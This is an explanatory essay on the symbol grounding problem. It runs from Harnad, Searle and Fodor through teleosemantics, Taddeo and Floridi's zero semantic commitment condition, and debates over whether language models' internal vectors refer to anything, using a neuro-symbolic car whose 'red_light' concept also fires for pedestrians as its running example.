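# Symbol Grounding in Artificial Agents: Can Perceptual Concepts Be Guaranteed to Mean What We Intend?

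## The symbol grounding problem and what "grounded as intended" means

The symbol grounding problem is how the symbols inside a system, such as the words in a mind or the variables in a program, come to be about things in the world. A program can store the word "horse", combine it with other words and print true sentences about horses by following rules that operate on the word's shape. Those rules don't connect the word to horses, and grounding is that missing connection. The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the problem its standard formulation in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* in 1990, when he was asking how minds work. Engineers who build artificial agents now face a more practical version when they name a symbol, train an agent to use it, and need to know whether the symbol refers to what its name suggests.

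### A car that stops when it should

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the practical problem with a simplified driving task. A car must stop or go based on an image from its dashboard camera. Its software is neuro-symbolic, which means that it combines a neural network with explicit rules. The network estimates what is in the image, and might give `red_light` a probability of 0.9, `pedestrian` 0.2 and `green_light` 0.1. The software then applies a rule to these values, so that the car stops if there is a pedestrian or a red light and otherwise goes. The network is the *concept extractor*, the learned part of a system that turns raw input into concept values. The *inference layer* derives an answer or action from those values, here by applying the rule.

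Each of the three symbols expresses a *perceptual concept*, a category that an agent applies based on sensor input. The *extension* of a concept is the set of things it applies to. The *intended concept* is the one the designers meant the symbol to express, which for `red_light` applies to all scenes with a red traffic light in view and no others.

Designers usually train such a system on images paired with the correct action, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. Suppose that after training, `red_light` switches on for both red lights and pedestrians, while `pedestrian` stays off. The car still stops for red lights and for people crossing the road, and drives on when neither is there. Checking its actions would not reveal the fault, even if the training images covered every possible combination of lights and people, because the rule requires the same action in both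 cases. But an engineer who looked up the reason for a stop would sometimes find `red_light` in a scene without a traffic light.

This may not matter to someone who only wants correct actions on similar roads under the same rule, but it matters a great deal once the concepts are used in another system. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), an earlier paper with the same example, describes an autonomous ambulance that reuses the car's concepts and adds a rule allowing it to ignore red lights in an emergency. If a person steps into the road during an emergency, `red_light` switches on, the emergency rule overrides it, and the ambulance keeps going.

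The ambulance is a thought experiment, but Marconato and colleagues list many neuro-symbolic systems that learned wrong concepts of this kind under ordinary training. Most of these cases come from benchmark tasks, and the researchers acknowledge that it is hard to tell how often the problem occurs in real applications.

### The Chinese room and the robot reply

Whether `red_light` means anything at all to the car is an older dispute. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) targets a group of Yale programs that answered questions about short stories, such as one about a man who orders a hamburger. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing, and he uses an English rulebook to choose which characters to hand back, based only on their shapes. If the rules are good enough, his answers match those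 of a native speaker, but he still understands nothing of the stories. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. In his view, any meaning the symbols seem to have is in the minds of the people who write the program and read its output.

Proponents of one response, the robot reply, accept this verdict on the room but attribute it to the room's isolation. They argue that if the computer were put in a robot with a camera and limbs, its symbols would acquire meaning from its interactions with things. Searle answered that a camera only supplies more symbols, which he could process by rule from inside the robot without knowing that they came from a camera. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Searle had shown,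 at most, that a man with a rulebook is the wrong kind of causal link between symbols and the world, not that every causal link is wrong. Fodor admitted that the right kind was unknown.

The car in the example has a camera, which gives it the kind of causal link that the robot reply requires. But `red_light` is also linked to pedestrians. Even a reader who sides with Fodor against Searle has to ask what a symbol connects to, which is a question for theories of reference.

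### Harnad's problem and his solution

Harnad accepted Searle's argument against the view that thinking consists entirely of manipulating symbols. He defined a symbol system as having tokens of arbitrary shape, explicit rules that combine them by shape alone, and a structure that someone can interpret systematically as being about something. He asked how that interpretation could be intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

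Harnad illustrated the problem with a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Suppose someone has to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone. Each entry explains unknown characters with other unknown characters, so looking them up never leads to anything the learner understands. Harnad calls this version difficult, since cryptologists have done something similar with ancient languages by using a first language and their knowledge of the world. Now suppose the learner has no first language. Harnad thinks this version is impossible, and closer to the task a purely symbolic mind would face. Defenders of the symbolic picture replied that the symbols need only connect to the world "in the right way". Harnad answered that finding the right way is practically the whole problem of cognition.

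Harnad's own proposal builds up from the senses, starting with two abilities that are easy to confuse. An agent *discriminates* when it tells two inputs apart and judges how similar they are. It *identifies* when it gives every member of a category the same name, despite their differences.

Discrimination needs only what Harnad calls iconic representations, which are internal analog copies of the patterns that objects cast on the sense organs. A horse's icon preserves the shape of its projection on the retina, and the agent can compare two horses by superimposing their icons and registering the mismatch. Icons are no use for identification because there are too many of them and they blend continuously into one another, so nothing in an icon marks where horses end and mules begin.

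To identify an object, the agent has to reduce its icons to *categorical representations*, which keep only the invariant features that reliably distinguish members of a category from the non-members it could confuse them with. A few of the detectors for these features may be innate, but evolution is unlikely to have produced one for every category, so the agent must learn most of them. Harnad suggested using a neural network that receives icons together with feedback about their names, and adjusts its weights until it names the icons correctly. The names of these categories are the elementary symbols.

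At this point the agent has, in Harnad's words, "just an inert taxonomy". It responds "horse" to horses, but this does not amount to asserting that something is a horse. The last step is to combine the names. In Harnad's example, "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes". Someone who had learned to identify horses and stripes could use this description to recognise the first zebra they saw. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes", and Harnad expected the rest of a language to be grounded in the same way.

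Errors also pass down this way. If an agent's "horse" also covers donkeys, then its "zebra" covers a donkey with painted stripes, and the mistake in `red_light` affects every rule that contains it. The car's design resembles Harnad's scheme fairly closely, with the concept extractor replacing the feature detectors and the inference layer combining the extractor's output. But the car's network receives feedback only about stopping and going, not about names as Harnad's does. If someone had labelled the training images with "red light" and "pedestrian", the confusion would have shown up as an error during training. Even then, Harnad says that learning resolves confusions only *provisionally*, based on the sample of alternatives the agent has encountered so far.

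Harnad offered two tests of whether the scheme had worked. The system must meet the formal definition of a symbol system, and it must be able to discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. If it passes both, he held, its meanings are intrinsic to it, though he added that this did not guarantee that it had captured subjective meaning. By 2012, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was arguing that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack the feeling of understanding.

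William Rapaport raised a different objection in 1995, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) takes up. Rapaport pointed out that Harnad's scheme links an internal representation of a word to an internal representation of the perceived world. Both are inside the agent, so the scheme may only widen the circle of symbols. This seems right about what the agent has access to, but it gives too little weight to causal history. Horses cause horse icons, but they don't cause dictionary entries in any comparable way. The objection still has force in a case like the car's, where pedestrians and red lights produce the same internal state and the agent has no way to notice.

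### Three questions about a symbol

The driving example and the Chinese room raise different questions. One is whether the symbol has meaning for the agent, independent of its interpreters. Searle and Harnad argued about this question, and language models have revived the argument. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad argued that ChatGPT lacks understanding because it has no direct sensorimotor grounding. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) contends that such models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it, because they work on texts whose human authors had already done the grounding. By contrast, Wu, Ma and colleagues traced the internal computations of several models in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) and report that grounding can emerge without any training objective aimed at it. They found that attention heads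 (components that move information from one part of the input to another) in the middle layers gather information about the described or depicted environment and use it to predict the matching word.

Some of this disagreement is about the word "grounding". *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) discusses the distinctions that the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière draw between referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic grounding. Wu and colleagues' finding that a word prediction draws on the environment is evidence of a connection between the two, but it would take further argument to show understanding in Searle's sense.

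Another question is whether the symbol's extension matches the intended concept. An agent might form, entirely from its own experience, a category that covers whatever requires it to stop. That category would be as much the agent's own as any concept could be, but it would be the wrong one for a symbol named `red_light`. Conversely, a detector that engineers trained on human-labeled images might activate for red lights and nothing else, and Searle would still say that its meaning existed only in the engineers' heads.

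Robotics researchers have sometimes declared the grounding problem solved, or partly solved, while considering only the agent and not what its designers intended its symbols to mean. Cangelosi (2011), in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, divided the problem into three parts: how an agent autonomously links symbols to referents, how it develops relations among its symbols, and how a society of agents comes to share them. He saw much progress on the first and third parts but very little on the second. A population of robots could succeed at all three and still settle on categories that their designers did not intend.

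A concept that matches its intended meaning may also stop matching it in new situations. The extension of `red_light` might be exactly right on the roads where engineers tested it but include brake lights or shop signs somewhere else. Such a difference between the situations in training or testing and those the agent meets later is called a *distribution shift*. Further learning can also change a concept's extension. Marconato and colleagues describe fine-tuning the faulty car on a task that adds stop signs, after which its network may come to equate stop signs with red lights. In the ambulance case, by contrast, the extension was wrong from the start, and the new rule only exposed the error.

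A symbol is "grounded as intended" if its extension matches the intended concept across the situations where the agent will use it. We can investigate this without first deciding whether the agent understands anything.

### Three strengths of guarantee

A guarantee that a concept is correct can mean three different things. The strongest is a proof under stated assumptions. Some of the theorems that Marconato and colleagues review concern whether the intended concept extractor is the only one that fits the training data perfectly. If it is, any system that achieves a perfect fit must have learned the intended concepts. The theorems assume unlimited data and that the true concept values are enough to determine the correct action. Several also require that each image determine its concept values unambiguously. The proof doesn't show whether these assumptions hold for a particular car on particular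 roads.

Engineers can formally verify that a car always stops when its `pedestrian` symbol is on, but this proof doesn't show that the symbol turns on when there is a person in the road. The car in the example would pass even though its `pedestrian` symbol stays off when there is a person in the road.

A statistical bound works with finite data and tolerates some error. Suppose engineers draw 3,000 images at random from the roads the car will drive on, have people label them for red lights, and find that `red_light` is correct every time. They can then say with 95% confidence that its error rate on such images is below about one in a thousand. This bound requires a random sample, and it may no longer hold if the roads change. The labels must also record whether each image shows a red light. If the engineers had recorded only whether the car stopped correctly, they would have bounded its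 rate of wrong actions but not the error rate of `red_light`.

The weakest guarantee is a record of passed tests. Engineers choose the cases, such as rain, glare and a partly hidden signal, and the system handles each one. Because the engineers did not draw the cases at random, the record can't be used to estimate an error rate for untested cases. However, hand-picked tests can deliberately include rare scenes that a random sample might miss. For example, a test in which a person crosses in front of the car while the light is green would immediately expose the faulty `red_light`, provided that the tester checks the symbol as well as the brakes.

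## What makes a concept refer to one thing rather than another

The `red_light` symbol in the faulty car switches on for red traffic lights and for pedestrians. It might mean "red light" and be wrong whenever a pedestrian sets it off, or it might mean "red light or pedestrian" and be right every time. The designers will say it is wrong about pedestrians, but so far their only evidence is the name they gave it. To decide which meaning is correct, we need a theory of *content*, the philosophers' term for what an internal state is about.

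### Causal theories and the disjunction problem

The simplest theory is that a state is about whatever reliably causes it. Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke, and a state that horses reliably cause carries information about horses in the same way. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a strict version of this idea in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). On his definition, a state carries the information that something is a horse only if the probability that it is a horse, given the state, is 1.

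Jerry Fodor, whose objection to Searle came up earlier, identified a problem with the view that a state means whatever reliably causes it. Suppose a state in a woman's head fires when she sees a horse, and also when she sees a cow on a dark night. We would like to say that the state means "horse" and that she has mistaken the cow for one. But cows on dark nights cause the state just as reliably as horses do, so on this view it means "horse or cow on a dark night", and she has made no mistake. The same reasoning makes the cause of every apparent error part of what the state means. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or" in the resulting content. It is serious because a state that can't be wrong doesn't seem to represent anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give the failure to account for error as a main reason why causal relations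 alone cannot fix content.

Dretske tried to explain how error is possible by treating the learning period as special. While someone is learning "horse", a teacher corrects her until only horses set off a particular mental state. What sets off the state by the end of that period fixes its content, so if a cow sets it off later, the learner has made a mistake. Fodor replied that no principled line separates learning from use. He also argued that if the teacher had happened to show her a cow on a dark night during the lessons, it would have set off the state too, so she had learned to respond to "horse or cow on a dark night" all along.

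A trained neural network will respond in some way to every possible input, including those that the training set left out. The training set alone doesn't show which of its responses to the omitted inputs are errors.

Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, compares the two causal links. Cows on dark nights set off the "horse" state only because horses do, so if horses stopped setting it off, cows would stop too. Horses would still set it off even if cows never did, so the state means "horse". Critics complain that Fodor never explains where the asymmetry comes from. The faulty car may have no such asymmetry. Training rewarded the network for stopping at red lights and for stopping at pedestrians, and it's hard to see why either link should depend on the other. By Fodor's test, the symbol probably does mean "red light or pedestrian".

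### Teleosemantics and the frog

Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which a state represents what selection or training shaped it to track. The idea comes from biological function. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals have hearts, so pumping is the heart's function. A diseased heart that pumps badly still has that function, which is why we can say it is failing.

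Internal states can have functions in the same sense. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the example of neurons in the visual area V1, which fire when an edge is in view. Evolution kept these neurons because of their connection with edges, so their function is to detect edges. When one fires without an edge, it misrepresents. Likewise, if the "horse" state exists because it helped its owner deal with horses, it malfunctions when a cow triggers it, even if cows do so reliably.

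Versions of the theory locate the function in different places. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued that learning can give a state a function within a single lifetime. When a state that already indicates something comes to control a movement *because* of what it indicates, it acquires the function of indicating that thing. Ruth Millikan focused instead on the mechanisms that use the state. On her account, the state's content is the condition that had to hold for those mechanisms to do their job on the occasions when they succeeded.

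The standard test case is the frog. When a fly crosses a frog's visual field, cells in its retina fire and its tongue strikes. The cells also fire at small metal pellets. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2023) gives the usual teleosemantic account, in which the firing has the function of detecting flies because frogs whose detectors reliably tracked flies survived. On this account, the firing misrepresents when a pellet sets it off.

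But it isn't clear that the function is to detect *flies*. The frog snaps at any small, dark, moving thing, and in the ponds where frogs evolved nearly all such things were flies. A description of the selected trait as "fires at flies" picks out the same frogs, the same firings and the same meals as "fires at small, dark, moving things". Fodor concluded that an appeal to selection cannot choose between them. Teleosemanticists have chosen anyway, in different ways. Karen Neander came to defend "small, dark, moving thing", because that is what the frog's visual system can pick up. Millikan's approach favours something closer to "frog food", because the frog's digestion needed food and being a fly as such did nothing for it. They disagree about which strikes are mistakes:

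| Proposed content | The frog strikes at a pellet | The frog strikes at a poisonous fly |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | Error | Correct |
| Small, dark, moving thing | Correct | Correct |
| Frog food | Error | Error |

The frog example matters to engineers because it shows that a history of selection or training fixes a concept's content only up to the distinctions that affected success during that history. Had pellets been common in the ancestral ponds, frogs that swallowed them would have gone hungry more often, and selection could have favored frogs that distinguished prey from pellets.

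Awkwardly, teleosemantics implies that the faulty car's `red_light` symbol did not misrepresent the pedestrian it switched on for. Training rewarded correct stops, and the car was correct to stop for the pedestrian, so the symbol did what training shaped it to do and the mistake is in its name. If the car had been trained on labelled images instead, the same response would be an error, because training would have selected against it.

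### The zero semantic commitment condition

When an artificial agent's states have functions, people have usually helped to create them, by choosing the task, writing the reward or supplying labels. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007), rule out some of this help. They want to know how an agent could develop meanings for its symbols autonomously, and they hold that an explanation begs the question if there is meaning in it from the start. They therefore require every solution to satisfy the *zero semantic commitment condition*, or Z condition. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, quotes it from a later book by Floridi as three clauses:

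- No innatism: the agent may not start out with semantic resources already installed.
- No externalism: nobody who already has meanings may upload semantic resources from outside.
- The agent may have capacities and resources of its own. Taddeo and Floridi mention computational, syntactic, procedural and perceptual ones, and add that none of them may already be semantic.

In an earlier review, Taddeo and Floridi examined eight strategies for grounding symbols through sensors and movement and concluded that none met this demanding standard. According to Müller, these systems either had something built in that marked certain data as a success, as the robot Kismet did, or learned from a teacher who already knew the language. Harnad's scheme also needs such a teacher, because someone has to tell the network whether it has named each icon correctly.

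Taddeo and Floridi offer *action-based semantics* as a solution that meets the condition. Their example is FOTOC, a robot that moves around a laboratory and is made of two machines. Machine 1 interacts with the environment, and each kind of action, such as turning left or keeping straight, puts it into a different internal state. Machine 2 reads only Machine 1's states. When a new state arrives, Machine 2 assigns it an unused symbol and stores the pair. When the same state arrives again, it repeats the stored symbol. If *e* is an interaction with the environment, Machine 1's state is *f*(*e*) and the symbol is *g*(*f*(*e*)). The internal state serves as the symbol's meaning, and through that state the symbol names the action.

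A symbol for turning left gets its meaning from the turn itself, whether FOTOC turned to avoid an obstacle, at random or by mistake. Taddeo and Floridi deliberately leave the robot's purposes out of their account of meaning, because a goal would bring in a standard of success, and they would then have to explain where the standard came from.

Machine 2 reads states more coarsely than Machine 1 produces them. If it cannot tell a left turn from a right turn, it will use one symbol for both, which an observer would probably translate as "turning". Taddeo and Floridi warn against taking such translations literally. They say we should not assume there is a "proper" way of abstracting that would produce "some magic overlap" between the agent's abstractions and ours.

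FOTOC also has to learn to use its symbols consistently, because the earliest agents of this type might attach one symbol to several states. Taddeo and Floridi suggest that frequently used pairings grow stronger until they are stable, as connections between neurons do under Hebb's rule. They use an evolutionary algorithm to explain where this rule comes from. Each niche of an environment gives extra energy to agents with certain features, so agents with stable pairings survive in a niche that favours such pairings. The agents can then come to share symbols through a guessing game in which one agent names its state and another responds with an action, such as hiding from a predator. Agents that respond appropriately live longer. Taddeo and Floridi insist that the symbols have meanings before the game begins and that the game only spreads them.

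### Objections, and five problems with one name

Müller argues that nothing can meet the Z condition, including action-based semantics. A symbol has a meaning only if there are right and wrong ways to use it, so something must count as success for the agent, which requires the agent to have goals. If FOTOC has goals, they are either built in or supplied from outside, which is what Taddeo and Floridi objected to in rival systems. If it has none, it is like a sunflower turning towards the sun, which Taddeo and Floridi agree requires no semantic resources. The philosopher Krystyna Bielecka also rejected the proposal in a paper from the same year, *Why Taddeo and Floridi Did Not Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*.

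The disjunction problem makes the difficulty more precise. Suppose one of FOTOC's wheels slips, and the slip puts Machine 1 into a state that Machine 2 cannot tell apart from the state for turning left. Machine 2 will produce the symbol for turning left. On action-based semantics this seems not to be an error, because the symbol refers to every action that leads to an indistinguishable state, and the slip is now one of them. This result follows directly from the way the robot assigns meanings, and Fodor presented results of this kind as a reason to reject a theory.

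The evolutionary part of the account could supply the missing standard, since agents that use a symbol wrongly get eaten. But then the meaning would come from a history of selection, as in teleosemantics, and Floridi denies in his book that action-based semantics presupposes any such theory. Another question is who arranged the niches. Taddeo and Floridi reply that the agents merely adapt to whatever bias they find in their environment, with no programmer supervising them. That reply works for a natural environment, but in a simulation a programmer chose to reward stable pairings because they are useful for having a language.

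Müller thinks the deeper trouble is that people use "the grounding problem" for at least five different problems:

1. If thinking is computation over symbols, a thinker needs grounded symbols before it can start.
2. We want a system that produces meaningful symbols but has no goals, whether innate or external.
3. We want to find the settings that make a system link words to the right types of object.
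4. We want to understand how some species came to have semantics.
5. We want to build a system with meaning in it out of a syntactic computer with sensors and actuators.

Taddeo and Floridi are seeking the goal-free system. When the roboticist Luc Steels announced in 2008 that the symbol grounding problem was solved, his achievement was closer to finding the right settings. Müller asks for whom communication between Steels's robots counts as a success, and points out that the programmers defined success and chose the settings. He suggests that only the last two problems on his list can be solved, and that philosophers will not solve them.

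His complaint about the settings is reasonable if the question is whether the robot's words mean anything to the robot. But it isn't a problem for an engineer who wants `red_light` to respond to red lights, since she wants her settings to produce that link.

### Can an agent's concepts be both its own and the intended ones?

An agent that meets the Z condition gets none of its meanings from its designers, so nothing yet ties its concepts to what they intended. Taddeo and Floridi don't allow anyone to assume such a tie. Designers can create one by labelling images or correcting mistakes, but doing so breaks the clause against externalism. They therefore seem to have to choose between a concept that is the agent's own and one that is correct.

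For most purposes, artificial agents don't have to meet the Z condition. The condition concerns where a symbol's meaning came from, which can vary independently of whether the symbol applies to the things we intend. Someone who labels ten thousand pictures of traffic lights isn't explaining how meaning first arises, or trying to. Children also learn many of their words from people who already know them. They fail the condition as badly as a network trained on labels does, yet nobody concludes that their words are meaningless. So the condition makes sense as a restriction on explanations of how meaning began, but is much less plausible as a test of whether a particular symbol has meaning.

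An agent might also arrive at the intended concept without being taught. Taddeo and Floridi expect different populations of agents to evolve functionally similar semantics, because most kinds of agent share some basic needs. Designers can make the intended concept more likely to form by choosing the agent's sensors and surroundings, which the third clause seems to permit. A robot without colour vision, for example, is unlikely to form a concept that separates red lights from green ones by colour.

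However, this only makes a match more likely. To find out whether there is one, the designers have to compare the agent's concept with their own. The comparison alone doesn't change the agent. But suppose the designers train a hundred agents without labels, keep the one whose category happens to fit red lights, and scrap the rest. Nobody has uploaded a meaning into the remaining agent, but it is in use only because people who already had the concept selected it. Some teleosemanticists might say that this selection gives the agent's state the function of detecting red lights. Whether the procedure breaks the clause against externalism depends on how strictly one reads "uploaded". On the strictest reading, the designers' concept must not influence which agent exists or gets used. The clause then conflicts with guaranteeing a match, because any guarantee has to use the intended concept as a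 standard at some point. A looser reading allows the designers to check a concept after the agent has developed it by itself.

### Language models and the vector grounding problem

Language models are a hard case for all of these theories. A model trained only on text has processed the word "horse" many times, but no horse has ever caused one of its states through a camera or a microphone. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether such a model's internal vectors are about anything outside language. They distinguish several kinds of grounding and argue that only *referential grounding*, the connection between a representation and the thing in the world it stands for, solves this problem. The other kinds, by themselves, connect representations to further representations.

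Their account of referential grounding combines the two approaches from the start of this section. A state is grounded if it has the right causal-informational relations to something in the world and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying information about that thing.

Some argue that a text-only model can meet the causal condition indirectly, because the people who write the text interact with the world, and the world influences what they write. Humans rely on similar causal chains. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from what others have said or written, but their thoughts still refer to it.

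The selection condition is harder to meet because a language model learns to predict the next token, roughly a word or part of a word, and whether a prediction is correct depends only on the text. The 2023 argument therefore relies mainly on later training with human feedback. People rank the model's answers by criteria that include truthfulness, which depends on the world, and further training makes highly ranked kinds of answer more likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that if an internal state survives this training because the information it carries helps the model give true answers, it has acquired the function of carrying that information. They are more tentative about models that only learn to predict text. The best candidates are models trained in narrow domains such as board games, where a model that predicts legal moves may come to track the position on the board.

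If this is right, a system does not need a body or a camera for referential grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that having them is not enough. They imagine an implant called a sensorigraph, which records everything a person perceives and every movement she makes from birth. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of millions of such recordings would have rich links between words, sights, sounds and movements. But its training would reward it only for predicting recordings, just as a language model's training rewards it only for predicting text. In a later post about the published paper, they similarly argue that a language model that sends commands to a robot body through a separate controller gains no new ability to refer just because another part of the system moves.

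They contrast this with recent robots such as those running Google's Gemini Robotics models, which are trained on images, language and records of movement. Some of these robots' internal states persist because they help the robots choose actions that change the world as intended. Likewise, the car in the driving example has a camera, but what its symbols refer to depends on what its training rewarded.

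### Whether the models have borrowed their grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) deny in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models and Why LLMs Circumvent the Symbol Grounding Problem* that language models have any grounding of their own. They compare two routes from a person's situation *h*, such as wanting to know an airline's refund policy, to a set of claims about the world. On the first, she consults reliable texts and interprets them, which gives *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*). On the second, she prompts a model and interprets its output, which gives *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*). The model's answer is sound if *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) ⊆ *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*), meaning that it contains no claim that she couldn't have drawn from the texts. An invented refund policy makes the answer unsound, even if the model also gives the real one.

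Humans also have a direct link to the world through experience, which models lack. Floridi and colleagues conclude from this that models only circumvent the grounding problem. Against Coelho Mollo and Millière, they argue that even if some of a model's states track features of the world, the tracking is parasitic on the work of human authors. They extend this to systems with cameras and robot bodies, arguing that pixels and sensor readings are only more representations.

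The formal framework does not prove this conclusion. The model's route has no link to the world because Floridi and colleagues left it out of their diagram, and the two sides disagree about whether an indirect link through text should count. The extension to robots is also hard to reconcile with Floridi's earlier work. In 2007, he and Taddeo thought that FOTOC, an imaginary robot with a light sensor on each side, could ground its symbols. FOTOC's sensor readings are representations just as much as a modern robot's are.

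The framework is more useful for asking whether a symbol matches what we intended. Floridi and colleagues accept that a model's answers are sound in many situations, but they hold that the model has no grounding even then. On their view, a system can reliably agree with us without meaning anything by what it produces. Their test is limited, however, because it compares the model's claims with what a person would conclude from the texts rather than with the facts, so a falsehood that the texts support will pass.

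Cojocariu directly attacks the use of teleosemantics. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but his paper cites work from 2026.) He accepts that training a language model involves real selection, and asks what the selection is *for*. Frogs that miss flies starve, so the world does the selecting, and the animal whose states acquire content is the one whose survival is at stake. A language model is selected for producing adequate language. When the criterion is truth, human raters supply it from their own dealings with the world, so the model's norms and its connection to things are both borrowed.

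He adds that causal ancestry differs from causal coupling. The frog's cells stop firing when the fly leaves. Fires helped cause the texts that shaped a model's state for "fire", but no fire switches that state on or off. He imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their use of "outside", "heavy" and "storm" shifts as they adapt to life there, but the model keeps producing advice to step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on Martian texts.

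The complaint about borrowed norms is weaker than the complaint about coupling. Suppose a handler trains a dog to sit when it smells explosives. The handler alone sets the standard of success, since the dog gains nothing from finding explosives except a reward. Yet it seems natural to say that the dog's state represents explosives, and that the dog is wrong when it sits beside a bag of cheese. If so, a state can have content even when its norms are borrowed. The example doesn't answer the complaint about coupling, however, because the dog can smell the explosives itself.

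The Mars case, which is meant to support that complaint, shows most clearly that the model's associations are out of date. Cojocariu himself calls the model "a map of Earth carried to Mars", and a map of Earth is still about Earth. The settlers have discovered a severe distribution shift, which matters a great deal to anyone who relies on the model but doesn't show that the model's states were never about anything.

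Cojocariu's better argument is that human feedback selects for text that satisfies the raters. Raters reward what they believe to be true, so where they are mistaken, training rewards the false answer and penalises the true one. The frog's history left the content of its state open because flies and small dark moving things almost always occurred together in its pond. In the model's training, truth and approval sometimes differed, and the reward then followed approval. A strict teleosemanticist might therefore say that the model's states have the function of tracking what raters would accept. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the states were mostly reinforced for tracking facts, because raters are mostly right about the questions they check. The same doubt applies to a detector trained on human labels, which may have learned to track what the labellers would call a red light.

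### Grounding and felt understanding

Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly do not claim that language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what referential grounding is good for if it does not establish understanding. One answer is that it would allow a state to be right or wrong about something, which the disjunction problem put in doubt. A question about a symbol's extension requires only that possibility.

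Harnad thinks grounding requires more. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a blog post commenting on the abstract of the 2023 preprint, he distinguishes direct from indirect grounding. A word is directly grounded for someone who can recognise and handle the things it refers to. Most words don't need direct grounding, because people can learn them from other words. He cites research suggesting that someone with about a thousand grounded words could learn the rest of a dictionary from its definitions. But those thousand words must be grounded in some way other than through definitions.

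This weakens the comparison with uranium. People who have only read about uranium understand what they read through words such as "metal" and "heavy", and they have grounded at least some of these words in their own experience. Blind people learn about colour in a similar way. A text-only model has no such words to start from, and Harnad concludes that its words mean something only to us. Coelho Mollo and Millière now consider the models' complete dependence on human intermediaries a substantial difference from the biological case, but they don't think it rules out reference.

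In 2012, Harnad argued that direct grounding does not guarantee that a robot would feel that it understood, which leaves open whether such a robot would feel anything. The title of his 2007 paper with Peter Scherzer recommends postponing the question of feeling: "First, scale up to the robotic Turing test, then worry about feeling". He sounds more generous in the 2023 post, where he says he would be ready to believe that a very different, synthetic robot understands and means what it says, if it were autonomous and nobody could tell its performance from a person's over a lifetime. This is compatible with his 2012 argument, because a lifetime of human-like performance might be the best reason we could have to credit a robot with understanding and still not prove that it feels anything.

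Müller similarly distinguishes an easy problem of grounding from a hard one, following David Chalmers's distinction for consciousness. The easy problem is to explain and reproduce what meaning enables an agent to do. The hard problem is to explain how physics gives rise to meaning, and Müller thinks this includes the experience of understanding, which the robotics experiments do not address. He considers only the easy problem urgent.

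Solving the hard problem would not tell the car's designers whether `red_light` covers pedestrians, since an agent could feel that it understood a symbol perfectly and still apply it to the wrong things. Referential grounding would not tell them either. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the content of language models, if they have any, may be partly or fully "alien". A model's training and standards of success differ from ours, so it may track features that matter for prediction or reward but don't match our categories, even though people wrote all the text it learned from.

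## The argument that perceptual concepts must come from experience and keep changing

Designers might hope to avoid alien categories by writing the intended concept down in advance. They would define "red light" in terms of camera readings, install the definition, and leave nothing to training. Philosophers and roboticists have given reasons to think that this cannot work for everyday categories. Put together, their reasons make an argument with two premises and two conclusions:

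1. Everyday categories have no complete definition in terms of sensor readings.
2. The boundaries of these categories depend on cases that nobody has met yet.
3. Therefore, any specification that people write in advance will be incomplete.
4. Therefore, an agent has to learn such categories from experience and keep revising them.

The argument is persuasive against hand-written definitions. It less clearly rules out a category that an agent learns once and then keeps, or a guarantee about such a category.

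### Open texture

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most empirical concepts have what he called *open texture*. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, explain that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any other fact settles whether the word applies. Waismann imagines checking that there is a cat next door by seeing it, stroking it and hearing it purr. Later the creature grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. You could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, and the way people have used "cat" so far doesn't settle which.

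Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but we can sharpen it by agreeing to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. Open texture can't be removed this way because the person writing the rule doesn't know which cases it will fail to cover. The philosopher Simon Blackburn gives the example of "mother". People could once assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. When technology made it possible for different women to do each, the word's existing meaning didn't settle which of them was the mother.

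The concept of a red light has gaps of the same kind. Suppose a lorry ahead of the car is carrying a traffic signal to a junction, and the signal is showing red. The designers probably never considered whether they meant the concept to include it. Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, discusses a well-known legal example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A definition that lists cars, buses and trucks works until someone arrives on a hoverboard or in an electric wheelchair. A longer list would help, but on Waismann's view nobody can be sure that it includes everything it should.

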